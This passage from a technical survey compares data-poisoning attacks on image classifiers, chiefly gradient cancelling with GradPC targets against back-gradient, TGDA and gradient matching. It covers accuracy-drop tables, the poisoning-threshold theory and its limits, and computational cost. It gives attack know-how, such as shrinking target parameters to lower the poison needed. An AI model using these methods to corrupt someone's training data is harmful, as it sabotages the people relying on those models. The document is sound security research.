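Choosing a model first also lowered accuracy more than attacks that follow the validation loss directly in a test on 1s and 7s. With a poisoning ratio of 0.30, the new attack reduced an SVM's accuracy from 98.9% to 84.3%, while the min-max attack reduced it to 92.9% and a gradient attack in the style of 2012 reduced it to 96.8%. The gradient attack was so slow that the researchers had to add 100 copies of each point it produced, which may have weakened it.

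*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) also uses target parameters, but to estimate how hard a single test example is to attack. These parameters make the model misclassify that example.

### Stronger targets from parameter corruption

Label flipping is a crude way to make a target model. Lu and colleagues instead used parameter corruption, which changes a trained model's parameters directly. Sun, Zhang and colleagues had developed it to measure how fragile a model's parameters are, in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

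If g is the gradient of the loss at the trained parameters, a small change a to the parameters changes the loss by about a·g. Among all changes of length ε, the one that raises the loss fastest points along the gradient:

a = ε g / ‖g‖

If the limit applies to each parameter separately, every parameter moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. A random change does much less, because a random direction in a space with millions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Sun and colleagues let each parameter of a 34-layer image classifier move by at most 0.001. Following the gradient cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.3% to 36.1%, while random changes of the same size had no noticeable effect.

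Lu and colleagues call this method GradPC. They use ε_w for the size of the parameter change relative to the original parameters. They compared GradPC with TGDA at a poisoning ratio of 0.03. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points, with the size of the change TGDA caused in brackets.

| MNIST model | GradPC, ε_w = 0.1 | GradPC, ε_w = 0.5 | GradPC, ε_w = 1 | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
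| Logistic regression | 2.63 | 22.55 | 70.87 | 2.79 (2.45) |
| Three-layer network | 0.99 | 20.03 | 66.90 | 1.50 (0.55) |
| Convolutional network | 0.44 | 24.78 | 86.15 | 1.11 (0.74) |

TGDA changed the parameters a lot, but mostly in directions that did little harm. On logistic regression, it changed them almost five times as much as GradPC did at ε_w = 0.5, yet caused about an eighth of the damage. Very bad models therefore exist at least as close to the clean model as the ones TGDA produced, but it was still unknown whether training on any poisoned data could produce them.

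However, GradPC does not find the worst nearby model. At ε_w = 0.1, random changes lowered accuracy by 11.11, 15.37 and 27.13 points on the three models, far more than GradPC did. This contradicts the earlier finding that random changes are nearly harmless, and Lu and colleagues do not explain it. At ε_w = 1, GradPC again did more damage than random changes, though only slightly more on two of the models.

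Yao-Liang Yu, one of the three researchers, compares parameter corruption to adversarial examples, but with the parameters changed and the input fixed. In the lecture slides *Data Poisoning* (2024), Yu also notes that overwriting a model directly is less practical than poisoning its data. An attacker who can overwrite the model doesn't need poison, so GradPC matters here only as a source of targets.

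### Damage against reachability

A larger ε_w gives a more damaging target, but the target also becomes harder to reach. Lu and colleagues quantify this with a threshold τ, the poisoning ratio below which their theory rules a target out. They recommend choosing a target as follows:

1. Use GradPC to make several targets with different values of ε_w.
2. Discard those whose threshold is above the available poisoning ratio.
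3. Run gradient cancelling on the rest, and keep those for which the objective falls below a tenth of its starting value when the ratio is close to τ.
4. Choose the target that causes the largest accuracy drop on the validation set.

Their main experiments do not follow this procedure at small ratios. They used one target per model throughout, with thresholds between 0.98 and 2.48, so the attacks with ratios of 0.03 and 0.1 could not reach their targets. The damage in those runs comes from moving the trained model part of the way to the target, as with the out-of-reach decoys in the KKT attack.

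### Gradient matching as a baseline

Lu and colleagues compared gradient cancelling with TGDA and with gradient matching, which other researchers had designed to cause an error on one chosen input. To make gradient matching lower overall accuracy instead, they used a reversed loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This loss is small when the model is wrong. The attacker computes the gradient of the reversed loss on clean data and adjusts the poison until the gradient of the ordinary loss on the poison points the same way. Training on the poison should push the model towards mistakes.

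Gradient matching normally compares only the directions of the two gradients and ignores their lengths. It also doesn't specify which parameters training should reach. In the linear regression test, it led to different parameters at each poisoning ratio, while gradient cancelling led to the same parameters at all of them. Gradient matching is a reasonable baseline because the two methods are similar, but a poor result here is weak evidence of how well it works in its original use.

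### Results on neural networks

The tests covered three MNIST models, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the larger ResNet-34 on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 small training photographs. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues kept 30% of the training images for validation. They ran gradient cancelling for 1,000 passes and measured the damage by retraining from scratch, as is standard. GradPC did not use the test images.

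Each cell in the last three columns gives the accuracy drops at poisoning ratios of 0.03, 0.1 and 1.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Target's drop | Gradient cancelling | Gradient matching | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 70.87 | 22.97 / 63.83 / 67.01 | 3.33 / 8.14 / 12.13 | 2.79 / 4.01 / 8.97 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 20.03 | 6.10 / 9.77 / 12.05 | 2.82 / 3.71 / 4.03 | 1.50 / 1.72 / 5.49 |
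| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 24.78 | 9.55 / 20.10 / 23.80 | 2.01 / 3.80 / 6.94 | 1.11 / 1.31 / 4.76 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 21.69 | 13.73 / 16.40 / 18.33 | 6.01 / 7.62 / 9.80 | 5.54 / 6.28 / 17.21 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 24.77 | 13.22 / 16.11 / 20.15 | 5.53 / 7.72 / 10.85 | 4.42 / 6.52 / 14.33 |

Gradient cancelling did the most damage in every comparison. At a ratio of 0.03, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points, more than twice the drop from either of the other attacks. The error rose from about 5% to almost 19%. On the convolutional MNIST network, gradient cancelling did almost nine times as much damage as TGDA.

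More poison always increased the damage, but on the large networks most of the damage came from the first 3%. Raising the ratio from 0.03 to 1, about 33 times as many poisoned images, increased the accuracy drop on ResNet-18 by only a third. TGDA gained much more from the extra images and did almost as much damage as gradient cancelling at the higher ratio.

Gradient cancelling's advantage over TGDA seems to come mostly from the choice of target. In another MNIST test, Lu and colleagues ran gradient cancelling with targets that TGDA had produced at a ratio of 1. With 3% poison, it lowered accuracy by 2.66, 1.39 and 0.98 points on the three models, slightly less than TGDA did with the same amount of poison. In this test, gradient cancelling was no better than TGDA at reaching mildly damaged models. It did much better when GradPC supplied a more damaged target model, which TGDA has no way to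 use.

These results may also understate the worst case, because a better choice of target might do more harm with the same amount of poison. The ResNet-18 target loses only 21.69 points, and the targets for the two MNIST networks are much milder than those GradPC produces at ε_w = 1.

An attacker who can replace clean images as well as add poisoned ones gains very little. When Lu and colleagues removed a random 3% of the clean MNIST images and put poisoned ones in their place, the drops in accuracy grew by 0.07 to 0.25 points. Removing the most useful images would presumably lower accuracy more.

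In all these tests, the attacker has the clean training data and knows the victim's architecture, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. The results also have no error bars. Most gaps between the attacks are too large for chance to explain, but differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise.

### What clipping does

The MNIST results in the table come from poison whose pixel values could fall outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean data, the drops shrank by between 38% and 58%:

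| MNIST model | Ratio | Drop without clipping | Drop with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 22.79 | 11.28 |
| | 0.1 | 63.83 | 26.77 |
| | 1 | 67.01 | 28.99 |
| Three-layer network | 0.03 | 6.10 | 3.25 |
| | 0.1 | 9.77 | 5.10 |
| | 1 | 12.05 | 6.53 |
| Convolutional network | 0.03 | 9.55 | 5.87 |
| | 0.1 | 20.10 | 12.50 |
| | 1 | 23.80 | 13.32 |

The first figure, 22.79, comes from the paper's results on defences, while its main results give 22.97 for the same attack. One of the two figures probably has its last two digits swapped, and the difference is too small to matter.

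Clipping weakens the attack because the few poisoned examples need large gradients to cancel those of the clean data. In a linear classifier, an example's gradient is its input multiplied by the model's prediction error, so larger pixel values can easily produce a larger gradient. An attacker who uploads pictures for others to collect is limited to clipped poison because ordinary image files can't store values outside the normal pixel range. The unclipped results apply to an attacker who can insert raw numbers into the training set.

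Even with clipping, gradient cancelling did more damage on MNIST than either baseline at the same ratio, though it beat gradient matching by only 0.43 points on the three-layer network at a ratio of 0.03. The clipped attack might be stronger than these figures show. The algorithm projects the poison after every step, which lets some pixels compensate for the limits on others, but the paper describes the clipped version as having "clipped output". If that means the poison was clipped only once, at the end, the attack could not adjust other pixels to compensate.

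Lu and colleagues give clipped results only for MNIST. The accuracy drops of 13.73 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.22 on TinyImageNet appear alongside the unclipped MNIST figures, so they are presumably unclipped too. This may partly explain why gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by less than one point in the CIFAR-10 test by Engstrom and colleagues, which allowed only valid pixels. Their training procedure or choice of target could also explain the gap. Until someone repeats both experiments under the same conditions, the 13.73-point drop is weak evidence about what an attacker could do with real image files.

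### Why a zero gradient does not guarantee the target

With a strictly convex loss, an attacker who cancels the gradient exactly at the target has determined where training will end. Neural networks have no such guarantee, as an example with one parameter shows. Suppose that the loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned data is

F(w) = ¼(w² − 1)²

A loss with gradient w³ − w has zero gradient at w = −1, 0 and 1. If the attacker's target is 0, training that starts at 0.1 moves away from it and ends at 1, because 0 is a local maximum. If the target is −1, which is a minimum, training from 0.1 still ends at 1. The poison has made the target a point where training could stop, but whether training gets there depends on the starting point and the shape of the loss.

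Lu and colleagues chose the zero-gradient condition to cover non-convex losses, and mention that one could add requirements on curvature or stability. Checking the curvature at the target would rule out local maxima, but it would not help with the second problem, because a network's loss can have many minima and the victim starts from random parameters.

The cancellation is also only approximate. At a ratio of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the attacker controls about 1,050 images, or 3.2 million pixel values, but has to cancel the gradient for each of ResNet-18's around 11 million parameters. Where the loss is nearly flat, even a small leftover gradient can move the end point of training a long way. Close to a minimum, a leftover gradient of 0.01 shifts the end point by 0.01 if the curvature is 1, but by 10 if the curvature is 0.001.

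These problems occurred in earlier experiments. When Suya and colleagues tried their one-point-at-a-time attack on a three-layer network, the results varied widely with the starting parameters and with how they divided the data into batches. The attack still failed when they fixed the starting parameters and trained on all the data at once. The loss seemed to converge towards the target model's, but accuracy on the digit they were attacking fell by less than 2%, even with about half as many poisoned points as clean ones. Further changes made the attack work on that type of network, but it remained erratic on convolutional ones.

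Gradient cancelling did better in the 2023 tests. When Lu and colleagues added enough poison to match the threshold τ, which took more poisoned images than clean ones, the retrained ResNet-18 lost 19.98 points of accuracy and the retrained ResNet-34 lost 22.79, nearly as much as their targets (21.69 and 24.77). This doesn't show that training reached the targets' parameters, because two networks can have the same accuracy and quite different parameters. Every run also used the same random seed, so the tests don't show how often a victim who starts from other parameters would end up with a similarly damaged model.

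## How much poison a chosen model requires

GradPC produced far worse digit classifiers than TGDA did with 3% poison. Either the earlier attacks were weak, or a small amount of poison cannot make training produce such bad models. In 2023 Lu and colleagues tried to find out which explanation was right by working out how much poison is needed to produce a given target model.

They call target parameters w "poisoning reachable" at a ratio ε_d if some permitted set of poisoned data ν exactly cancels the clean gradient at w:

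g(μ) + ε_d g(ν) = 0

Whether poisoned data can give a chosen model a zero gradient depends on the loss, the clean data, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, and the values a poisoned example may take. Raising the ratio never makes an achievable target unachievable, because the attacker can fill the extra places with copies of clean examples and keep the proportions of the mixture the same. Some models are unachievable at every ratio because no training data would give them a zero gradient.

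### The threshold for logistic regression

In logistic regression with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, an example's margin is s = y(w·x), which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. The loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), and its gradient with respect to w is −yx / (1 + e^s).

The cancelling condition is a list of equations, one per parameter. Yu's lecture slides reduce it to a single equation by taking the inner product with w:

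⟨w, g(μ)⟩ + ε_d ⟨w, g(ν)⟩ = 0

The inner product ⟨w, g⟩ is the rate at which the loss rises when all the parameters grow in proportion. If it is positive on the clean data, those data pull the target back towards zero, and the poison has to push outwards just as hard. One poisoned example contributes −s / (1 + e^s), where a negative value is an outward push:

| Margin s of the poisoned example | Contribution to ⟨w, g(ν)⟩ |
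|---|---|
| −10 | 10.0 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.269 |
| 1.28 | −0.278 |
| 3 | −0.142 |
| 10 | −0.0005 |

Only an example that the target model classifies correctly pushes outwards. Moving it further from the boundary strengthens the push at first, but the model soon gives the label a probability so close to 1 that the gradient almost vanishes. However large the input is, the strongest possible push is W(1/e), or about 0.28, where Lambert's function W(z) solves W e^W = z.

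Since ⟨w, g(ν)⟩ can't fall below −0.28, the poison can balance the clean data only if ε_d is at least

τ = max(⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / 0.28, 0)

A target with ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ = 0.28 needs as many poisoned examples as clean ones. Computing τ takes one pass over the clean data and no training.

The threshold is also sufficient if the attacker can use any input. The attacker places every poisoned example at the same point, x = αg(μ), with the label +1. Each example's gradient then lies along g(μ), so the right value of the single number α cancels all the entries at once. Lu and colleagues show that such an α exists exactly when ε_d ≥ τ.

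Poisoned examples have no corresponding limit on how hard they can pull inwards, as the first row of the table suggests. If the clean data push a target outwards, τ is zero and any positive amount of poison is enough.

### Other losses, and why least squares has no threshold

Among other losses for two-class models, the hinge loss of a support vector machine allows an outward push of up to 1, and the exponential loss used in AdaBoost allows about 0.37. Lu and colleagues also construct a smooth loss that is zero for every correctly classified example. No example can push outwards under that loss, so an attacker cannot reach a target that misclassifies any of the clean data, whatever the ratio. They note that such a loss may not be sensible to train with.

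Least-squares regression is at the other extreme. Its loss, ½(y − w·x)², has gradient (w·x − y)x, which can be any vector. An attacker can set x = g(μ) and y = w·x + 1/ε_d, which gives the poisoned example a gradient of −g(μ)/ε_d and cancels the clean data's gradient. So the attacker can reach any target with any positive amount of poison, even if the loss includes a penalty on the weights. However, small amounts of poison require extreme values. At a ratio of ε_d = 0.01, the poisoned y is 100 units away from the target model's prediction. Limiting the permitted values would bring back a threshold.

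Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, had already found the same contrast and constant. They asked how few training examples a teacher needs to make a model learn chosen parameters exactly, and named data poisoning as one application. Their problem has no clean data, but a penalty on the weights has much the same effect, pulling the model towards zero. With this penalty, least squares needs one example, while logistic regression needs the penalty's strength times the squared length of w, divided by 0.2785 and rounded up. For a strength of 0.1 and a squared length of 100, that is 36 examples.

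### A worked example with three points

Lu and colleagues illustrate the threshold with three clean points on a line. The points at −1 and 1 are labelled positive, and the point at 0 is labelled negative. The model has a slope and an offset, so they write each input as (x, 1), where the constant 1 multiplies the offset.

By symmetry, the best slope is zero. The offset then has to match the overall odds of two positives to one negative, so the clean optimum is (0, ln 2). Suppose the attacker wants to double it, to (0, 2 ln 2). At that target the average clean gradient is (0, 2/15), which gives

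⟨w, g(μ)⟩ = 2 ln 2 × 2/15 ≈ 0.185

τ ≈ 0.185 / 0.2785 ≈ 0.664

Lu and colleagues round intermediate values and get a ratio of about 0.67. Counting points gives nearly the same answer. An offset of 2 ln 2 means odds of four to one, so the attacker has to add two positive points to the three clean ones, a ratio of 0.667.

The small difference between 0.664 and 0.667 arises because the theorem lets the attacker choose every entry of the poisoned input, including the constant entry that is supposed to be 1. This matters much more if the attacker wants to halve the optimum. The clean data then push outwards, so τ is zero and, according to the theorem, any amount of poison is enough. But ordinary software adds the 1 itself. Halving the offset then means odds of about 1.41 to one, which requires 0.41 of a negative example for every three clean points, or a ratio of about 0.14. For a classifier with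 an ordinary offset, the theorem still rules targets out correctly but can understate the poison needed to reach those it allows.

When Lu and colleagues ran gradient cancelling on the doubled target at a ratio of 0.52, the remaining gradient did not reach zero at any learning rate they tried. After they divided the target by 1.1, which lowered its threshold to about 0.51, the gradient reached zero without tuning.

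### Smaller targets need less poison

A linear classifier with two classes predicts from the sign of w·x, so halving w lowers the model's confidence without changing its predictions. Halving w also lowers the poisoning threshold, because the training loss depends on confidence as well as on the predicted class.

For a linear model, halving the target w reduces a positive threshold τ by at least half. The factor w in ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is half as large, and because the loss is convex, its slope in the direction of w is no larger nearer the origin. The attacker can bring τ arbitrarily close to zero by shrinking the target further.

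The effect also appeared on MNIST. Lu and colleagues halved each target and ran the attack again, without clipping the poison:

| MNIST model | Target | τ | Drop at ratio 0.03 | Drop at 0.1 | Drop at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | w | 1.15 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| | w/2 | 0.54 | 44.11 | 67.22 | 79.55 |
| Three-layer network | w | 2.48 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| | w/2 | 1.41 | 9.29 | 11.01 | 15.33 |
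| Convolutional network | w | 0.98 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| | w/2 | 0.42 | 12.03 | 21.55 | 24.56 |

Halving the target increased the damage in every case. At a ratio of 0.03, it nearly doubled the accuracy drop for logistic regression. The main comparison with other attacks used the original targets, so it understated the damage gradient cancelling could do with the same data.

In the table, the halved logistic regression target has the same accuracy as the original target, 70.87 points below the clean model, but training on the poison lowered accuracy by 79.55 points. Training must have ended at a less accurate model than the target. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so the poison had not cancelled the gradient exactly, even though the ratio was well above the threshold.

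Liu and Zhu noticed the same effect of scale in teaching. A teacher who cares only about the decision boundary can scale the target down until a single example is enough to teach it to a logistic regression model without an offset.

With two classes and no restriction on inputs, an attacker with any positive amount of poison can make logistic regression copy the predictions of any linear classifier, including one that gets nearly everything wrong. The attacker does this by scaling down the target model's parameters until its threshold falls below the available poison ratio. At a ratio of 0.01, the poisoned inputs must be about 200 times as long as the average clean gradient. Limits on input values can therefore protect a model even when the attacker has enough poison to meet the threshold, which is consistent with the large effect of clipping on MNIST.

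### What the theorems prove for more classes and for networks

With c classes, the parameters form a matrix and so does the cancelling condition. Lu and colleagues again reduce it to a single number, this time by adding up the diagonal entries of a c-by-c matrix. The result is

τ(c) = max(⟨W, G(μ)⟩ / W((c − 1)/e), 0)

where the W in the numerator is the parameter matrix, G(μ) is its average clean gradient, and the W in the denominator is Lambert's function. The denominator is 0.28 for two classes, 1.10 for ten and 3.15 for 200. A poisoned example can push harder when there are more wrong classes for the model to spread its probability over, so the threshold falls.

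Keeping only the diagonal discards most of the conditions the poison has to satisfy. Poison that meets the remaining condition may fail the others, so τ(c) can rule a target out but can't show that it is reachable.

For a neural network, the same calculation covers only the last layer, using the features computed by the earlier layers in place of the inputs. The poison must also cancel the gradients of those earlier layers, but the bound does not include this requirement.

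| Model and permitted data | Below the threshold | At or above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes, any input | out of reach | reachable |
| Logistic regression, two classes, limited inputs | out of reach | may be reachable |
| Linear model, more than two classes | out of reach | may be reachable |
| Neural network | out of reach | may be reachable |

"Reachable" here means only that the gradient is zero, not that a network's training will end there.

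The bound for networks could probably be tighter. Lu and colleagues point out that multiplying the parameters by any other matrix before taking the inner product gives another necessary condition, and that one could search for the matrix that rules out the most. They also show that the poison must contain at least as many distinct examples as the rank of the clean gradient matrix for the last layer. Lu (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, writes that the theory "determines the minimum amount of poisoned data required". This overstates the result for networks, because the true minimum may be far above the bound.

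### The experiments use a threshold that the theory does not prove

For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, Lu and colleagues reported τ from the two-class formula, τ(2), rather than τ(10) or τ(200), because they found it "much more indicative" of when the attack succeeds. τ(2) is about four times the proven bound for ten classes and 11 times the bound for 200.

The table converts their values to the proven bound. The last two columns give the accuracy drop from gradient cancelling as a percentage of the target's drop.

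| Model | τ(2) | Proven τ(c) | At ratio 0.1 | At ratio τ(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 1.15 | 0.29 | 90% | 98% |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 2.48 | 0.63 | 49% | 95% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.98 | 0.25 | 81% | 96% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.29 | 0.33 | 76% | 92% |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 1.08 | 0.096 | 65% | 92% |

At a ratio of 0.1, the proven bound still rules out the first four targets but no longer rules out the one for ResNet-34. At a ratio of 1, it rules out none of them.

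One result shows that τ(2) can't be a true lower limit when there are ten classes. Lu and colleagues calculated τ(2) = 2.33 for a logistic regression model that TGDA had produced at a ratio of 1. If that model's training had converged, a ratio of 1 was evidently enough to produce it, which is consistent with the proven threshold of about 0.59.

Lu and colleagues also show that on MNIST, gradient cancelling leaves a sizeable gradient when the ratio is below τ(2), which they take as confirmation of the theory. But when they aimed gradient cancelling at the TGDA model with a ratio of 1, accuracy fell by only 5.53 points, compared with 8.97 for the model itself. The attack can apparently fail to reproduce a model that the same amount of poison has already produced, so its failures are weak evidence that a target is unreachable.

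### Is there a phase transition?

Lu and colleagues describe the threshold as a "phase transition", meaning that poisoning suddenly starts to work once the ratio crosses τ. Their clearest evidence comes from a two-dimensional dataset of 200 points in four small clusters, which logistic regression classifies perfectly. They chose a grid of target models that all have zero accuracy, and gradient cancelling reduced the accuracy to zero only when the ratio was at least τ. Tests on ten-dimensional synthetic data and on the digits 1 and 7 gave similar results, although with more dimensions the attack needed a ratio above τ to get close to the target. They attribute this to slower optimization.

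On the full MNIST task, the damage shows no such jump. Logistic regression lost 63.83 points of accuracy at a ratio of 0.1, which is less than a tenth of the poison required by τ(2) and about a third of that required by the proven bound. Raising the ratio from 0.1 to 1.15 increased the loss by only about 6 points. Most of the convolutional network's accuracy drop had also occurred by a ratio of 0.1.

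These results don't contradict the theorem, which concerns exact reproduction of a particular set of parameters. An attacker who wants errors can accept any bad model. Poison that falls short of its target can still move the trained model most of the way there, and scaling down the target's parameters lowers the threshold without changing the errors.

A general limit on damage would have to hold for every model that is bad enough. Lu and colleagues define success this way for an attacker with a set of acceptable targets, but note that checking all of them may not be computationally feasible. For two-class logistic regression with unrestricted inputs, the scaling argument already shows that there is no positive minimum amount of poison. So the threshold can't explain why earlier attacks did so little damage to logistic regression, since gradient cancelling did far more with the same 3% of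 poison.

### Breakdown points and malicious noise

The breakdown point, an older measure from statistics, is the smallest fraction of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. It is effectively zero for an average or a least-squares fit, because a single extreme point can move either one any distance. Lu and colleagues add that an attacker can choose exactly where the least-squares fit ends up.

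The main danger to logistic regression is that outliers shrink its coefficients towards zero, rather than making them grow without limit. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) calls this "implosion breakdown". In its one-variable example, adding five and then ten outliers to one class flattened the fitted curve. When the data also contained 999 irrelevant variables, the outliers made the one useful variable hard to tell from the noise. This agrees with the low thresholds of small targets, because poison can shrink a logistic model's coefficients much more easily than it can enlarge them.

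Learning theorists have studied a similar attacker since the 1980s under the name "malicious noise", where an adversary adds examples to the training data. In the stronger "nasty noise" model, the adversary can also remove some. They usually study how much error an adversary can force on the worst possible data distribution, whereas τ applies to one target and one actual dataset. For example, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves lower bounds for attacks on individual predictions. For any learning algorithm, including a randomized one, the proof constructs a distribution on which a small poisoning budget does harm. This means that no algorithm is safe on all data, but it gives little information about a particular dataset such as MNIST.

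### Later uses of the threshold

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* applies τ(c) to attacks on single images. The researchers used 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 100 from each class. For each image and each wrong label, they changed a clean model's parameters just enough to produce that label, then calculated the threshold for the resulting model. Finding all nine thresholds for an image took about 30 seconds. The average thresholds ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0034, far below those for models with lowered overall accuracy, and below the 1% of poison used in the attacks.

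The thresholds were only a rough guide to which attacks would work. In eight of the ten classes, the wrong label that was hardest to induce had a higher average threshold than the one that was easiest, but the order was reversed for dogs and horses. The thresholds also varied so much between images that their standard deviations were usually larger than their averages.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) calculates bounds on how far an attacker can move a network's parameters during training. These bounds cover every model that training could produce, so no target has to be chosen first. To see how tight the bounds were, the researchers ran attacks that pushed selected parameters in chosen directions while changing each input value by at most 0.02. The method accounts for the path of training and the limits on the poison, which τ leaves out.

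The optimal attack that Suya and colleagues worked out for one-dimensional data also accounts for every model the poison could produce. It therefore gives an upper limit on the damage that poisoning can do, but only in this simple case.

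## Back-gradient and gradient cancelling side by side

The threshold in the previous section applies to attackers who choose a damaged model in advance and aim for it. Back-gradient poisoning doesn't aim for one, so the two attacks can only be compared on how they work, what resources they need and how much damage they do.

| | Back-gradient poisoning | Gradient cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity optimized | Validation loss after T training steps | Size of the training gradient at the target parameters |
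| Knowledge assumed | Clean training data, architecture, loss, training procedure | Clean training data, architecture, loss |
| Training inside the loop | T steps before every move | None |
| Examples moved together | One | All |
| Labels | Wrong from the start, then fixed | Correct and fixed |
| Theory of success | None on how much damage to expect | Rules out some targets at a given ratio; no guarantee for networks |
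| Models tested | Logistic regression, Adaline, a 10-neuron network, a small convolutional network | Logistic regression, two small networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 |

Gradient cancelling requires less knowledge of how the victim trains than the back-gradient attack does. A point where the training gradient is zero is a resting point for plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam, at least when each step uses all the data, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the learning rate or the number of steps. A back-gradient attacker differentiates through one training procedure, and a wrong guess about it gives a wrong hypergradient. Both attackers need the victim's exact loss. In gradient cancelling, if the victim's loss includes a weight penalty that the attacker left out, the gradient at the target weights is no longer zero.

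### The shared mixed derivative

Both attacks move a poisoned input x by multiplying the same kind of matrix by a vector. The matrix is the mixed derivative ∇_x∇_w ℓ, called M in the earlier sections, which records how an example's loss gradient changes when its pixels change. If s is a small positive step size that absorbs the constants, the updates are

back-gradient: x_new = x − s × Σ_t M_tᵀ a_{t+1}

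gradient cancelling: x_new = x − s × Mᵀ r

In the first line, a_{t+1} is the validation gradient propagated back from the end of training to step t + 1, and M_t is the mixed derivative at the parameters w_t. In the second line, r is the part of the training gradient that the poison has not yet cancelled, and M is the mixed derivative at the target parameters.

Both lines have a minus sign, although one attack aims to raise a quantity and the other aims to lower one. Moving x by −s Mᵀu changes the example's gradient by about −s MMᵀu, which has a zero or negative component along u. In the back-gradient attack, u is the vector a. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so this change pushes them along a, which raises the validation loss. In gradient cancelling, u is r, and the change makes r smaller.

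The two vectors behave differently in the one-parameter model from the earlier sections, which has nine clean points at zero and one poisoned point z. M is always −1 in this model, so each attack adds a multiple of its vector to z. The back-gradient example uses three training steps from w = 0, a learning rate of 0.05, and validation data at zero. The gradient-cancelling example uses a target of w = 1.

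| z | Back-gradient push | Gradient-cancelling push |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.008 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 9 |
| 6 | 0.046 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.092 | −2 |

The sizes are not comparable, because each attacker chooses its own step size. Back-gradient pushes z harder the further it goes and never stops by itself, while gradient cancelling slows down and stops at 10. If valid points must lie between −6 and 6, both attacks end at 6 when z starts at 1. When z starts at −1, back-gradient ends at −6, which does as much damage as 6, and gradient cancelling still ends at 6.

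Only the back-gradient update uses the validation loss. The vector r contains no information about errors on clean inputs, so the harm in gradient cancelling has to come from the choice of target.

The mixed derivative, M, may also explain why the two attacks can treat labels differently. In logistic regression, M approaches zero as the model becomes confident of an example's label, so an attack on a well-trained model would barely change a correctly labelled image. Back-gradient starts with wrongly labelled examples, which the model fits badly. Gradient cancelling computes M at the damaged model, which can fit correctly labelled images badly too. On MNIST, the damaged logistic regression misclassifies almost four in five test images.

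### Relative cost

Lu and colleagues gave no running times for gradient cancelling in 2023, but they wrote that the matrix-vector product takes "essentially as much" computation "as gradient calculation". Counting operations allows a rough comparison. The table counts one gradient on one example as one unit and each product with a second-derivative matrix as two units. It covers logistic regression on MNIST with 42,000 clean and 1,260 poisoned images, uses T = 60 from the 2017 digit experiments, and assumes that every training step uses all the data.

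| | Back-gradient | Gradient cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| One move | 7.8 million, for one image | 3,780, for all 1,260 images |
| Longer run | 9.8 billion to move every image once | 3.8 million for 1,000 passes |

A complete gradient-cancelling attack therefore computes about half as many gradients as moving a single image once by back-gradient. This count excludes training the clean model from which the attacker makes the target, which would add about 4.2 million gradients for 100 passes through the data. Trying several targets would multiply the number of gradients in the attack itself.

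Much of the gap comes from moving the images one at a time. An attacker who reused the backward pass for all of them could move every image once by computing about 8 million gradients. That is still about 2,000 times the computation of one gradient-cancelling pass, although the two attacks may need different numbers of moves.

The measured times for back-gradient are consistent with this. Based on the running times Lu and colleagues reported in 2022, crafting one poisoned image took an average of 77 seconds for logistic regression, 11 minutes for the three-layer network and 1.7 hours for the convolutional network. A better implementation than the published code might be much faster.

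### No study has run both attacks under one protocol

No published experiment appears to test back-gradient poisoning and gradient cancelling on the same data and victim model. Lu and colleagues compared back-gradient with TGDA in 2022. In 2023 they compared gradient cancelling with TGDA and gradient matching, but not with back-gradient. Lu's 2025 thesis covers the two papers in separate chapters and has no section comparing the two attacks. The poisoning tests in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* include neither attack.

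*Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) independently compared back-gradient with label flipping on small datasets, using a network with 10 hidden neurons and up to 10% poison. Averaged over five runs, back-gradient consistently did more damage than label flipping, and convolutional networks again seemed more resilient. These results support the 2017 findings on small models, but the comparison did not include gradient cancelling.

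The closest thing to a direct comparison is the CIFAR-10 experiment by Engstrom and colleagues. When every pixel had to be valid, their attack, which differentiates exactly through training, lowered accuracy far more than gradient cancelling did. It also relied on smoother training, so the result can't be credited to the 2017 back-gradient algorithm.

TGDA offers an indirect route, because both papers by Lu and colleagues report it on the same three MNIST models. At a poisoning ratio of 0.03, the accuracy drops in percentage points are:

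| MNIST model | Back-gradient | TGDA | Gradient cancelling, clipped | Gradient cancelling, unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.53 | 2.79 | 11.28 | 22.97 |
| Three-layer network | 0.37 | 1.50 | 3.25 | 6.10 |
| Convolutional network | 0.09 | 1.11 | 5.87 | 9.55 |

The clipped column is the fairer comparison with back-gradient, which also keeps its inputs within limits. Even with clipping, gradient cancelling did more than four times as much damage as back-gradient to logistic regression and nearly nine times as much to the three-layer network. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and they are reasonable evidence that gradient cancelling as published is stronger than the 2017 code on full-size MNIST.

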